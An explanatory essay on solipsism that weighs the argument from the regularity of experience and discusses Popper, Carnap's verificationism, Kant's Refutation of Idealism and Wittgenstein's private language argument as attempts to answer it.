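# Solipsism and the argument from the regularity and complexity of the external world

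## What solipsism claims and what a solipsist may use as evidence

Solipsism is the metaphysical view that only one's own mind exists. If it is true, what seem to be tables, planets and other people are only experiences in that mind. Hardly anyone believes this, but philosophers keep returning to it because any observation that seems to reveal an external world is itself another experience, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the view. A common reply is that experience is too orderly and detailed to be produced by the mind that has it.

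Solipsism claims that only one's own mind exists, which is a stronger claim than that a person can know only her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* treats external-world skepticism as the position that suspending judgment is the only justified attitude about anything outside one's own mind. Such a skeptic neither believes nor disbelieves that there is a table in the room, whereas a solipsist believes that there is no table. Because solipsism is a claim about what the universe contains, one can ask how well it fits the evidence.

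What a solipsist claims depends on who she is. Bertrand Russell observed that solipsism is a single doctrine only if it is true. If it is false, each person who asserts it makes a different claim, because each is talking about their own mind.

Some philosophers define solipsism more strictly. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, Stephen Thornton points out that the sole survivor of a nuclear war might correctly believe "I am the only mind which exists" without being a solipsist. He concludes that a real solipsist can attach no meaning to the idea of thoughts or pains other than her own. Evidence could never persuade such a person, because she would not understand the hypothesis it supported. But the example does not require so strong a definition, because the survivor, unlike a solipsist, still believes that the rubble exists.

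### How much belongs to one's own mind

Narrow solipsism is the view that only one's stream of conscious experience exists. Schwitzgebel and Moore call it radical solipsism in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*. On this view, there are no physical objects or other minds, and not even an unconscious part of one's own mind. Wide solipsism accepts that the unconscious part exists, but nothing beyond one's own mind.

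Wide and narrow solipsists differ in how they can explain dreams. A dreamer may meet a stranger who makes a joke that the dreamer did not see coming. A wide solipsist can suppose that an unconscious part of the mind composed the joke beforehand, and she can explain waking life in the same way. A narrow solipsist can give neither explanation, because she does not accept that the mind has an unconscious part.

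Schwitzgebel and Moore argue only against the narrow version. They think it is the more natural target, partly because earlier philosophers described solipsism that way. W. V. O. Quine, for example, wrote of a view that admits no world but "the pageants of one's own sense data". They also think the striking difference in what a person can know is between consciousness and everything else. For them, an unconscious part of one's own mind that invented the world would count as external. If the external world is instead defined as anything that exists besides one's own mind, the unconscious inventor is not part of it, and a result against narrow solipsism does not refute wide solipsism.

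Solipsists usually believe in their own past, but Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, questioned whether they are entitled to. He had once dreamt that he was terrified of the police because he "remembered" murdering the politician Lloyd George a month earlier, with the philosopher Whitehead as his accomplice. Remembering an event does not prove that it happened. A solipsist who stops believing in tables because inferences to them might be wrong should stop believing in her past and future for the same reason. Russell called the result "solipsism of the moment" and said that no solipsist had ever gone so far. As a claim about what exists, it is the view that there is nothing but present experience.

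This charge of inconsistency applies to a person who became a solipsist out of caution, but not to someone who proposes that one mind, with a history, is all there is, and who will compare that proposal with others. The argument from regularity needs the second kind of opponent. A single instant contains no regularities over time, so the argument has almost no data to use against solipsism of the moment.

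### One cat, several views

Suppose Ruth sees a grey cat walk behind a sofa and come out a minute later at the other end. Nearly everyone would say that the cat was there all along. That answer assumes realism, the view that an external physical world exists independently of anyone's experience. If Ruth is a solipsist, she thinks that there was a patch of grey in her visual field, then no patch, then a patch again, and that there was no physical cat or sofa.

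Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental, but unlike solipsists, they usually accept that many minds exist. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gives the eighteenth-century bishop George Berkeley as an example. Berkeley accepted that something goes on existing when people leave the room or shut their eyes, and took it to be an idea in the mind of God. Russell concludes that idealists agree with ordinary people that a table is real, and disagree only about what sort of thing it is.

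Ruth might also accept that the cat's body exists and doubt only that the cat feels anything. Applied to people, this is the problem of other minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes as the problem of justifying the belief that others have minds very like our own. Schwitzgebel and Moore remark that most authors who discuss this problem take the physical world for granted. The problem doesn't arise for a solipsist, because she does not accept that other people's bodies exist.

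Skeptical hypotheses are stories in which experience is just as it is but ordinary beliefs about the world are false. In one, a demon deceives a person about everything she seems to perceive. In the modern version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism* describes as a standard example, she is a brain in a vat and computers feed her her experiences. Both stories include an external world, since the demon, the vat and the computers exist outside her mind. An argument could therefore refute solipsism without refuting either story.

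### Descartes and the solitary mind

The demon comes from René Descartes, whose seventeenth-century method of doubt made solipsism thinkable. Descartes resolved to believe only what he saw quite clearly and distinctly to be true. A demon who deceived his senses might be very improbable, but it was possible, and that made everything he perceived doubtful. He could not doubt his own existence, because a demon cannot deceive someone who does not exist. At this stage, for all the thinker can tell, only his own mind exists. Descartes argued that other things exist too, because God is no deceiver and gave people their natural tendency to believe in a public world. Few modern philosophers accept this appeal to God, as Thornton observes, and without it the thinker still cannot be sure that anything exists beyond his own mind.

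Thornton writes that "no great philosopher has espoused solipsism", but he thinks it deserves attention because it comes from three assumptions that many people share: that one knows the contents of one's own mind best, that mental states have no necessary link to a body or its behavior, and that each person's experiences are private.

Russell thought that Descartes had claimed slightly too much, and took particular experiences as the certain starting point. When Russell looked at his brown table, he could be certain at once that "a brown colour is being seen", but not that a lasting person called "I" was seeing it.

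### What an argument may assume

Someone who wants to change Ruth's mind cannot use just any fact as evidence. Russell saw that it begs the question to infer a shared tablecloth from the fact that ten people at dinner all seem to see the same one. Ruth knows of the other diners only through sights and sounds in her own experience, so she has no reason to treat them as witnesses unless she already has reason to believe in things beyond that experience. Photographs and brain scans fail as evidence for the same reason.

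Schwitzgebel and Moore list what is left, and the list is longer than one might expect:

- what a person finds by introspection in her present experience;
- memories of earlier experiences, back to the start of the inquiry but no further;
- concepts, however she came by them, so long as they presuppose no external world;
- logic and the ordinary methods of science, including induction (expecting patterns in experience to continue), so far as these assume nothing beyond experience.

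They leave out memories of earlier days because they want to see whether a person can rebuild the world without the past as well, and because they distrust casual recollection, which is selective and makes poor scientific data. Under these rules, Ruth may not say that she closed her eyes, since that assumes she has a body, but she may say that she did something that seemed to her like closing them.

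An opponent may refuse even these premises. She may say that her memory of a minute ago could be false, or that past patterns give no reason to expect future ones. Nobody can satisfy an opponent who demands proof of every premise because, as Schwitzgebel explains in *The Weirdness of the World*, the demand leads to either an infinite regress or circular reasoning. But this opponent is no longer defending solipsism in particular. She has moved to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Pyrrhonian skepticism, the view that one should suspend judgment about every proposition.

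"Only my mind exists" is one of those propositions. Ruth cannot establish it from her present experience, because introspection reveals what she is experiencing but not whether anything else exists. If she gives up every inference that goes beyond the present moment, she loses her grounds for believing solipsism as well as her grounds for believing that the cat exists.

### The argument in four steps

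With these materials an opponent of solipsism can argue as follows.

1. My experience is involuntary, orderly and detailed, and some of what it contains is beyond my own abilities.
2. These features would be surprising if only my mind existed.
3. A source outside my mind would explain them.
4. So there probably is such a source.

Russell gave a famous early version of this argument in 1912. He granted that it is not logically absurd to suppose that the world consists of oneself and one's thoughts, feelings and sensations, but he held that objects independent of us explain our experiences more simply.

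A solipsist can accept the first premise if she takes "beyond my own abilities" to mean beyond what she can do consciously. Most of the dispute is over the second premise. A solipsist need not hold that a mind controls or understands everything it experiences, and nobody has observed a lone mind to learn what its experience is normally like. The conclusion is modest, since it is only probable and the source might be matter, God or Descartes's demon.

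The argument reaches its conclusion by inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. People reason this way all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who have a terrible row that ends their friendship. Someone who later sees them jogging together would naturally conclude that they made up. This conclusion does not follow logically from the evidence, as it would in a deduction, and no statistics about quarrels and joggers support it. Further information could also overturn it, such as learning that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money to settle.

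Francis Bacon's theory of heat is a closer parallel to Ruth's situation. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) describes how Bacon officially held that scientists should generalize from observed correlations, but also held that heat is the motion of parts too small to see. He could not have reached that view by generalizing, because nobody had observed the tiny parts and so there was no observed correlation between their motion and heat to extend. Ruth likewise can never compare an experience with its external cause, because whatever she observes is one more experience. Extrapolation alone therefore cannot support a conclusion about anything outside her mind, and the argument has to rely on abduction.

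A careful solipsist can use induction to predict her next experience from earlier ones, and decline to infer causes that she could never experience. Russell rejected this position in *Human Knowledge* (1948). He wrote that a solipsism which allows events in one's future or forgotten past "has no logical justification", since the principles of inference that it needs also lead to beliefs that it rejects. He would be right if induction were really a form of abduction, as some philosophers whom Dellsén cites believe. On their account, people expect the sun to rise tomorrow partly because of how they explain the sunrises so far. If induction can be justified without appeal to explanation, the solipsist can accept it and still decline to infer causes beyond her experience, but she then has to treat the regularities in her experience as facts with no explanation.

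An external source must also explain Ruth's experience better than anything a solipsist can offer, not just explain it. The four steps resemble a pattern of reasoning described by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which we observe a surprising fact, see that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Dellsén objects that incompatible hypotheses can all pass this test. For example, a burning object goes out in a vacuum, which we would expect if burning things combine with oxygen, but equally if they give off a substance, phlogiston, that needs air to receive it.

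Philosophers often judge explanations by their simplicity, their generality and their fit with well-established theories. Fit with established theories doesn't help against solipsism. When estranged friends are seen jogging together, reconciliation seems the best explanation because people know a good deal about how friends behave. Someone who takes solipsism seriously has set aside everything she believed about friends, so she has to compare the hypotheses with less background knowledge than any scientist has.

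The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a more general worry, that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot". This worry has less force than usual in an argument against solipsism, because either something exists besides Ruth's mind or nothing does. But saying only that something else exists does not explain why she saw a cat. Once her opponent begins to describe the source of her experience, the number of possible explanations is again unlimited, and the true one may be one that nobody has considered.

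## Why no observation can refute solipsism, and what follows from that

An observation refutes a hypothesis when the two cannot both be true. If Ruth believes that there is no cat in the house and then sees one on the stairs, she has to give up the belief or decide that she did not really see a cat. She never faces that choice under solipsism, because it implies that no cat exists outside her mind but does not imply that she won't have the experience of seeing one.

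Suppose a friend tries to convince her by filming the cat while it is behind the sofa, telling her that he saw it too, and finally putting it in her lap. The film and his testimony fail for the same reason as the photographs and the dinner guests, and the weight and fur she feels are also experiences. In each case, she can acknowledge the experience without accepting the fact about the world that he is trying to establish.

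It is odd that no observation can refute solipsism, because "nothing exists besides my mind" resembles "there are no white crows", which a single white crow would refute. Solipsism would likewise be false if a single thing existed outside Ruth's mind, and the cat, if it exists, is such a thing. But her experience of the cat could be the same whether or not it exists, so she can never observe that it is a counterexample. The same holds for anything else outside her mind.

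Solipsists often express this by saying that everything is a dream, but people ordinarily call something a dream in contrast to waking life. When Ruth says she only dreamt that her cat talked, she can check while awake that it doesn't. If she calls all her experience a dream, she has nothing left to contrast it with. Calling it a dream also doesn't explain why the grey patch that went behind the sofa came out again instead of vanishing.

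The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer compared solipsism to a small border fortress that nobody can capture but whose garrison can never come out, so an army can safely go round it. He thought the view called for "not so much a proof as a cure". The comparison fits Ruth, whom no observation can refute because she makes no claim about what she will experience. For the same reason, she cannot show her friend that he is wrong about anything. Bypassing solipsism does not refute it, however, so Schopenhauer's advice leaves open whether it is true.

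### Popper on two irrefutable views

The philosopher of science Karl Popper discussed the problem in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996, preface dated 1956). In a section called *The Metaphysical Problem*, he pointed out that we can never know a scientific theory to be true, even if it is. This may be a reason to suspend belief in the theory, but not to think it false.

He then turned to idealism, which he summed up as the doctrine that the world is my dream, with solipsism as its strongest form. Idealism is irrefutable, because an idealist can treat any refutation as part of the dream. Popper thought this a vice, though many people count it in a theory's favor. His general view was that a scientific theory informs us by ruling things out. A forecast of "rain or no rain", for example, gives no information about tomorrow's weather because it rules nothing out.

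Popper admitted that realism shares the fault of being irrefutable. Even a woman who died, woke up and found that her whole life had been a dream would not have refuted it. She could discover that she had been dreaming only if she could tell dreams from reality, and according to Popper, idealists say nobody can do this.

An observation that proved the existence of an external world would also refute solipsism, which denies that such a world exists. Since no observation can refute solipsism, none can prove that an external world exists. Likewise, if no observation can refute the existence of an external world, none can prove solipsism. This reasoning applies only to conclusive proof, so observations might still make one view more probable than the other.

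Popper thought idealists were right that realism cannot be positively established, but drew the wrong conclusion from this. Realism could not be established in this way even if it were true, so the failure to establish it is no evidence that it is false. His editor, W. W. Bartley, told him that Ralph Barton Perry had raised a similar point in 1910. Perry held that what he called the ego-centric predicament, roughly the fact that nobody can examine a thing without being aware of it, implies nothing about whether realism or idealism is true.

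Popper nevertheless declared that realism is true and idealism false, and that no factual knowledge has more or stronger arguments behind it than realism, though none of these arguments is conclusive. One way to criticize a theory that observation cannot refute is to ask why anybody came to hold it. According to Popper, philosophers such as Hume assumed that all knowledge derives from sense experience. It follows that a person can know only her present and past experiences, which are events in her own mind, and so the world becomes a collection of her ideas.

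Popper rejected the assumption that knowledge must be built from private experience. He thought that where a theory comes from has hardly any bearing on whether it is true, and he remembered an old peasant in the Tyrol who took thunder for the noise of heavy clouds colliding. The peasant's theory was probably closer to what he had seen and heard than a meteorologist's theory is, but it is wrong. If knowledge consists of guesses that people then criticize, it does not matter that nobody can construct the world out of private experience. Popper also argued against solipsism more directly, on the grounds that he could never have composed Bach's music himself.

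Popper's criticism works better against some solipsists than others. If Ruth became a solipsist because she thought she could know only her own ideas, he has removed her reason for it. If she proposes solipsism as a guess, he cannot object to its origin, since he holds that origins hardly matter. She may also object that his picture of inquiry, in which anybody can answer a guess with a counter-proposal, presupposes other people. She can still criticize her own guesses, but since observation will refute neither solipsism nor realism, she needs another standard for choosing between them.

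### The price of protection

Schwitzgebel and Moore propose judging a hypothesis by how well it predicts experience. They argue that a solipsist has only two ways to ensure in advance that her view will never conflict with a realist's predictions, and that both are bad.

She can predict nothing. When the cat goes behind the sofa, she says that a cat may come out, or a teapot, or no shape at all. The cat that then appears is compatible with her view but gives it little support, because a teapot would have been just as compatible. Her friend said that a grey cat would come out at the left-hand end within a minute or so, and he was right, though he could have been wrong. A hypothesis that rules nothing out has to spread probability over everything that might happen, so it gives little to what does happen.

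Alternatively, the solipsist can predict whatever the realist predicts, by saying that experience will go on exactly as if there were a cat. To work out what she will experience, she has to think about how fast cats walk, how long the sofa is and whether there might be a mouse behind it. She gets her predictions from a theory she rejects, and if realists change their minds about cats, she will have to change her predictions too. Schwitzgebel and Moore object that such a view generates no new predictions. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that it is realism under another name.

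A solipsist can also take a position between these two options by using induction on her own experiences. When Ruth does something that feels like moving her eyes to the left, what she sees shifts to the right, and she can state this as a law that mentions only experiences. With many such laws she could make predictions without copying anyone else's, but her predictions could fail, or her laws could turn out far clumsier than the realist's.

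Schwitzgebel and Moore test solipsism in roughly this form. They allow that it can accommodate ordinary patterns among sensations, but they take it to predict that a solipsist will find no sign of anything that reasons better than she does or retains details she has forgotten.

If that prediction fails, the solipsist can disown it by saying, for example, that an unknown law of experience produced the result directly. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that one awkward result doesn't decisively refute her. They object that she needs more such laws as the results come in, and that she thinks of them only afterwards. Scientists often abandon a theory for this sort of reason, even when no single observation contradicts it.

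A solipsist might object that she never believed the prediction Schwitzgebel and Moore made on her behalf. The objection is fair if she can say beforehand what she does expect, but otherwise she is again predicting nothing.

### Whether realism has the same problem

Realism has the same problem if we state it as baldly as solipsism. The claim that something exists besides my mind gives nobody a reason to expect a cat, since that something might be a lifeless rock or a demon with no fixed habits. Realists also protect their view when a prediction fails. If the cat never comes out, Ruth's friend will say that it climbed into the sofa through a hole in the lining, or that they mistook a shadow for a cat, rather than conclude that there is no external world. So a realist who objects to solipsism only because it is untestable is also objecting to his own view.

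The difference is that the friend can look for the hole, and if there isn't one, he has to reconsider his explanation. His beliefs about cats also lead him to expect things he wasn't trying to explain, such as hair on the carpet behind the sofa and loud meowing at feeding time. The bare claim that something exists outside Ruth's mind implies none of this. His expectations come from a detailed theory of what exists, which could have turned out wrong at many points.

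A fair comparison would be between a detailed realism and a detailed solipsism. Schwitzgebel and Moore's realism is detailed, since it includes computers and a graduate student who is good at chess. A world containing only Ruth and a rock would also be an external world, but their experiments there would presumably turn out as solipsism predicts.

Ruth can still ask which part of her friend's theory explains its successes. Perhaps the rule that grey patches reappear at the other end of sofas accounts for all of them, and the belief that there is a real cat adds nothing. She can then adopt the rule without the belief. But if the belief adds nothing, it is unclear what she is denying when she rejects it.

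### Whether the dispute has any content

Verificationists hold that a statement has meaning only if some experience could count for or against it. Some have concluded that realists and solipsists do not really disagree about anything. One was Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of unanswerable questions. In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of a 1928 work on pseudoproblems, he imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who travel to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain is only a legend. They will agree on whether it exists and, if it does, on its position, shape and height. Their answers differ only when they start talking as philosophers. The realist then adds that the mountain is also real, while the idealist replies that only their perceptions are real, or, if he is a solipsist, only his own.

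Carnap thought that neither of these additions is true or false. He did not require a meaningful statement to be one that somebody can check today, and he built up his criterion in stages:

- An experience *supports* a statement if the statement reports what was experienced, or follows from that and earlier experiences by deduction or induction.
- A statement is *testable* if we can say under what conditions an experience would occur that supports either the statement or its denial.
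- A statement has *factual content* if we can at least conceive of such an experience and describe it.

Carnap held that a statement must have factual content to be meaningful, but need not be testable. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" is testable, since one can go and look. "There is a shade of red that terrifies people who see it" is not testable, because nobody knows where to find the shade, but it has factual content because we can imagine seeing it and being terrified. "Jupiter sits in this cloud" has no factual content if the speaker adds that nothing could ever reveal Jupiter's presence, and Carnap thought it as meaningless as "bu ba bi". He put "the external world is real" in the same class. He suggested that people who say it may only be expressing a feeling, such as the feeling that a mountain is unfamiliar and resists their will.

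This would not help Ruth, because if "there is a real cat" is meaningless, so is "there is no real cat", and solipsism is no more true than realism.

Carnap's conclusion depends largely on what his definition of support counts as induction. If induction only extends patterns from some experiences to others, no experience could support a claim about a cause outside experience, and his conclusion follows. But if induction includes inference to the best explanation, the orderliness of Ruth's experience may support the claim that it has an external source. That claim would then have factual content by Carnap's own definition. He also relied on the fact that neither geographer proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Schwitzgebel and Moore have since proposed three, and anyone who thinks the results count even slightly against solipsism must accept that solipsism is meaningful.

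Thomas Jahn thinks Carnap's argument shows that talk about the nature of things "in themselves" is senseless, but he denies that it gets rid of the problem of the external world. The geographers can confirm that the mountain exists in the ordinary, empirical sense, but it remains an open question whether such confirmations support realism or idealism.

Another difficulty is whose experience counts. Carnap extended his argument to other minds, and held that "A is joyful" has the same theoretical content as a statement about A's movements, expressions and words. He thought the word "joyful" adds only an image of joy, which the speaker takes from her own case. But suppose Ruth's friend exists and is joyful. His joy supports "someone other than Ruth is joyful" as directly as an experience can support anything. If his experience counts, the statement is meaningful and solipsism is false. If only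 Ruth's experience counts, Carnap's criterion favors her from the outset, and her friend has no reason to accept it.

Verificationism has long been out of fashion among philosophers, but people keep returning to it. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defends a strong version on which beliefs are meaningless unless they constrain what a person expects to experience. Some readers objected that the post defeats itself, presumably because verificationism doesn't tell anyone what to expect. In a later discussion, the author replied that verificationism is a criterion of meaning, not part of a model of the world. This avoids the contradiction, but it also implies that a realist who prefers another criterion has not thereby made a mistake about the world.

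One reader offered a counterexample in which he rolls a die, sees a six and then erases the memory, so that nobody can ever verify the result. It is hard to believe that erasing the memory makes "it was a six" meaningless. Carnap could agree that the statement still has meaning, since he accepted statements that only past experience supports. It is harder to see how someone who ties meaning to expected future experience could agree.

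*The Short Case for Verificationism*, a follow-up by the same author, argues from the "level IV multiverse", the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as its own universe.

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we do not live in it.
3. If we do live in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we are in some worlds where they hold and in others where they fail.
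4. So we cannot know that such claims are meaningful.

On this view, Ruth's experiences would occur both in a structure that contains a cat and in one that contains only her mind. She would be in both structures, so the question of whether the cat exists would have no answer.

Readers objected to the third premise, which treats all the copies of a person as one observer. Someone could say that there are two Ruths, one who lives with a cat and one who is alone, and that neither can tell which she is. The question then has an answer for each of them, and a question that nobody can answer still has a meaning. The author replied that this objection merely denies the third premise. That is correct, but the possibility of a multiverse doesn't oblige anyone to accept the premise.

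Another reader suggested that realists could use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, to dismiss the multiverse as improbable. The author answered that the argument needs the multiverse only to be possible, not probable. But if a bare possibility is enough to rule out knowledge, then "know" is being used in a very strict sense, in which people know hardly anything. One reader also noticed that the conclusion is weaker than the title. At most, the argument shows that nobody can know verificationism to be false.

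### Unfalsifiable, unprovable, meaningless and equally reasonable

The claim that nobody can refute solipsism does not imply that the question is meaningless or that solipsism is as reasonable as realism, though people easily draw these conclusions.

Solipsism is both unfalsifiable and unprovable, and so is the bare claim that there is an external world. A claim can have one of these properties without the other. One example, adapted from Popper, is the claim that there is a word which heals a broken leg at once if somebody says it in the right way. We can't falsify this, because however many words we try, there is always another word or pronunciation left. But someone might find the word and show that it works, which would prove the claim by ordinary standards. By contrast, one sleepless cat would refute the claim that every cat sleeps, but no number of sleeping cats could prove it.

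A statement can be meaningful even if nobody can prove or refute it. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but anyone who can count understands the question. So to show that the dispute about solipsism is meaningless, a philosopher needs a theory of meaning as well as the fact that observation cannot settle it.

Even if neither of two claims can be refuted, one may be more reasonable than the other. Nobody can refute the claim about the healing word, but it would be foolish to think it as likely as not, because what we know about bones counts against it. An argument against solipsism cannot draw on such background knowledge, so it has to show either that solipsism is defective in itself or that an external source better explains her experiences.

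## Attempts to rule solipsism out without weighing evidence

Some philosophers have tried to defeat solipsism without comparing it to a rival. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody could know the order of her own experiences unless things existed outside her. Others have used one of Ludwig Wittgenstein's arguments to claim that a solipsist cannot even state her view. If either argument works, there is no need to ask how well solipsism explains the regularity of experience. G. E. Moore, David Hume and Wittgenstein in his last writings instead declined to argue on the solipsist's terms.

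### Kant's argument from awareness of time

Kant thought it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of things outside us on faith. He tried to supply the missing proof in the *Refutation of Idealism*, a short passage he added to the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. He was arguing against Descartes, whom he read as claiming that only "I am" is beyond doubt. Kant concludes that there are objects in space outside us, so his proof would refute a solipsist as well as someone who only doubts the external world.

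Applied to Ruth, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Ruth is aware that her experiences came in a certain order.
2. She can be aware of this only if she perceives something that lasts while her experiences change.
3. Nothing in her own mind can be that lasting thing.
4. So she perceives something lasting outside her mind.

The second step is the least obvious. Andrew Chignell's *Causal Refutations of Idealism* examines a reading of it that Paul Guyer and Georges Dicker defend. Suppose Ruth remembers swimming in the sea and walking home. On their reading, the two memories do not themselves show which event came first. She can work it out if she also remembers that the sun was high during the swim and low during the walk. Kant mentions the sun's motion relative to objects on the earth as an example of how we tell time.

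Kant defends the third step by arguing that whatever Ruth finds in her mind is another passing representation, which itself needs something lasting to give it a place in time. She cannot use the "I" that accompanies her thoughts either, because she only thinks this "I" and never observes it lasting. Descartes tried to infer an outer world from inner experience. If Kant is right, this gets the order backwards, because inner experience depends on perceiving outer things.

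Schwitzgebel and Moore object that Kant gives no clear argument for the claim that awareness of change requires lasting external things. A sense of change might be innate or come from experiences that overlap in time. Chignell gives an example of such overlap, in which someone thinks about the first half of a game while watching the second. Anyone who remembers that moment can tell which half came first.

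A mind might even contain its own clock. Chignell imagines a voice in someone's head that quietly counts the seconds from birth to death, and a tone that slowly rises in pitch throughout a life. With either, Ruth could date all her experiences without perceiving anything outside her mind. Guyer and Dicker admit that such a clock is possible, but reply that people do not have one. Chignell answers that this makes the argument a different kind of proof, because Kant wanted to show that inner experience is impossible without outer objects, and the repaired version relies on a fact about human psychology that could have been otherwise.

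### Whether an apparent world would be enough

Even if Ruth needs something lasting to date her experiences by, it might not have to exist. A dreamt sun crossing a dreamt sky would serve her just as well. Kant anticipated this objection and granted that people in dreams and delusions seem to perceive things that are not there. But he held that the imagination can only reproduce what earlier perceptions of real things supplied, so Ruth could be dreaming now but could not always have been dreaming. This reply relies on his claim to have already shown that outer perception requires outer objects, which the objection disputes.

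In 1968 Barry Stroud made the objection general, directing it at transcendental arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains that these start from something a skeptic accepts, such as her having experiences, and claim that it would be impossible without something she doubts. Stroud replied on the skeptic's behalf that, for the accepted thing to be possible, it is always enough that we *believe* the doubted thing exists, or that it looks as though it does. He later wrote that a successful argument would have to cross a "bridge of necessity" from facts about how people think to facts about a world that does not depend on their thinking. Critics point out that Stroud himself accepts necessary connections between one way of thinking and another, and does not explain why those are easier to establish. The complaint is fair, but it does not show how an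 argument could get from facts about thinking to facts about the world.

Donald Davidson tried to prove directly that other people exist. He argued that a thought is about something definite only because another creature responds to the same thing in a shared world, so a lone thinker would have no thoughts at all. One objection is that mindless robots could play the other creature's role. This objection would help someone who doubts that other people have minds, but not Ruth, since robots would also exist outside her mind. She would need Stroud's reply that companions who merely seem to exist are enough.

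Dicker offers a weaker version of Kant's argument. It starts from the premise that Ruth *seems* able to put her experiences in order, and its conclusion is only that she conceives of some of them as having external causes. Ruth can accept this and add that she is mistaken to conceive of them that way.

The stronger version has limits too, even if every step is sound. Chignell points out that it is about remembered experiences, so it shows at most that external objects existed when those experiences occurred. He imagines a person whom a demon begins to deceive in midlife. Ruth could similarly suppose that the world ended last Tuesday and her experience has continued without it.

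It is also unclear how independent of the mind Kant's objects are. He held that space belongs to how things appear to us, not to things as they are in themselves, so a solipsist might accept "objects in space" as appearances in her own mind. Sá Pereira (2025), in *Kant and Mendelssohn about Idealism*, argues that Kant's proof establishes something about the world only if awareness of oneself in time requires a lasting thing in itself, independent of the mind.

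Kant still has defenders. Heidemann (2022) claims in *Material Dependence and Kant's Refutation of Idealism* that the passage contains Kant's strongest argument against skepticism about the external world, and that readers have missed it. He interprets Kant as saying that inner sense, by which we are aware of our own states, depends on outer sense for its material. Kim (2024) reads Kant as diagnosing the error that makes Descartes's doubt attractive. On that reading, Kant's argument, like Popper's criticism of idealism, would remove a reason to become a solipsist without showing that solipsism is false.

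### The diary of a private sensation

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that a diary in a secret code does not count, because somebody could in principle break the code.

Suppose Ruth wants to record each time she has a certain sensation. She concentrates on it and writes "S" in her calendar. She cannot define "S" in other words, so the sign has to get its meaning from her concentrating on the sensation. A week later she writes "S" again. If this entry reports a fact, it must be possible for it to be wrong, but it is hard to see what could make it wrong. If "S" means whatever she is feeling as she writes it, she cannot make a mistake. If it means the sensation she had last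 week, that sensation is gone, and she has only her present impression that the two are alike. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and so it makes no sense to speak of being right.

The word "cat" is different because if Ruth calls a rolled-up jumper a cat, she can walk over and find out she was wrong, or her friend can tell her. Brian Garrett summarizes the reasoning in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*: any language needs a distinction between using a word correctly and merely seeming to, and a private language has no such distinction, so there cannot be a private language.

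David Pole applies this argument to solipsism in *The Notion of Logical Privacy*. Ruth needs a language to state her view, even silently to herself, and since she believes in nothing beyond her own mind, all its words must refer to her own experience. If no such language is possible, her view is worse than false, because it is "not even intelligibly expressible". The argument would also affect her opponents Schwitzgebel and Moore, who need concepts that presuppose no external world. If Wittgenstein is right, there may be no such concepts.

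But the argument would not prove that anyone besides Ruth exists. Pole finds that it requires only a language that other people *could* learn, not an actual community of speakers. It would not prove that the cat exists either, since showing that someone has talked nonsense does not show that the opposite is true. To prove that the cat exists, one would have to argue that Ruth's words have meaning and that they could not have it without public objects. That is a transcendental argument, and Stroud first directed his objection at arguments about what makes language possible. Ruth could also correct herself if the cat only seemed to be there whenever she went to look.

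### Whether memory can be the check

Ruth may reply that she can check by remembering what S felt like. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

Pole reports that Jonathan Bennett, drawing on A. J. Ayer, answered with a dilemma. If we distrust memory altogether, public objects will not help either. Ruth can look on the shelf to confirm that she left her keys there, but only if she still remembers what she was trying to confirm. If we trust memory in general, nothing prevents one memory from supporting another. Pole adds that on Wednesday, Ruth might remember Monday's sensation directly and also remember having recalled it on Tuesday. Because the two memories can agree or conflict, he thinks she can check one against the other.

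Some of Wittgenstein's defenders say that this misses the point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question is whether Ruth ever gave "S" a meaning. If she didn't, she has no meaning to remember, however good her memory is. If the sensation was an itch on her left arm, "S" might have meant that itch, any itch, or anything unpleasant, and concentrating on the sensation does not settle which. To settle it, she would already need some notion of the kind of thing she was naming.

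This is the better version of the argument, but Ruth can do more than attend to her sensation. Crispin Wright suggested that the diarist could name many sensations and look for regularities among them. Suppose she finds that S1, S2 and S3 always come in that order. If she then recognizes S3 straight after a sensation she labelled S1, she has reason to think the label was wrong. If a defender of Wittgenstein asks how the three signs got their meanings, Ruth can answer that they got them from their places in the pattern, as pieces in a game get their roles from the rules. It is not obvious that such a pattern must include anything outside her mind.

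Another difficulty is the case of a Robinson Crusoe, isolated from birth, who invents names for the trees around him. He too has only his memory and senses to rely on, yet he seems to be speaking a language. Defenders reply that we could in principle learn his language, because his trees exist independently of his impressions of them. Garrett objects that this reply assumes mistakes are possible only in a language others could learn. He argues that if Crusoe's words have meaning, it is because of facts about Crusoe and his island, not because a visitor might correct him.

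Garrett concludes that the diary argument fails. Stephen Law, in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, distinguishes three interpretations and thinks none succeeds. Madell (2017), in *Last Rites for the Private Language Argument*, calls the argument "multi-layered confusion".

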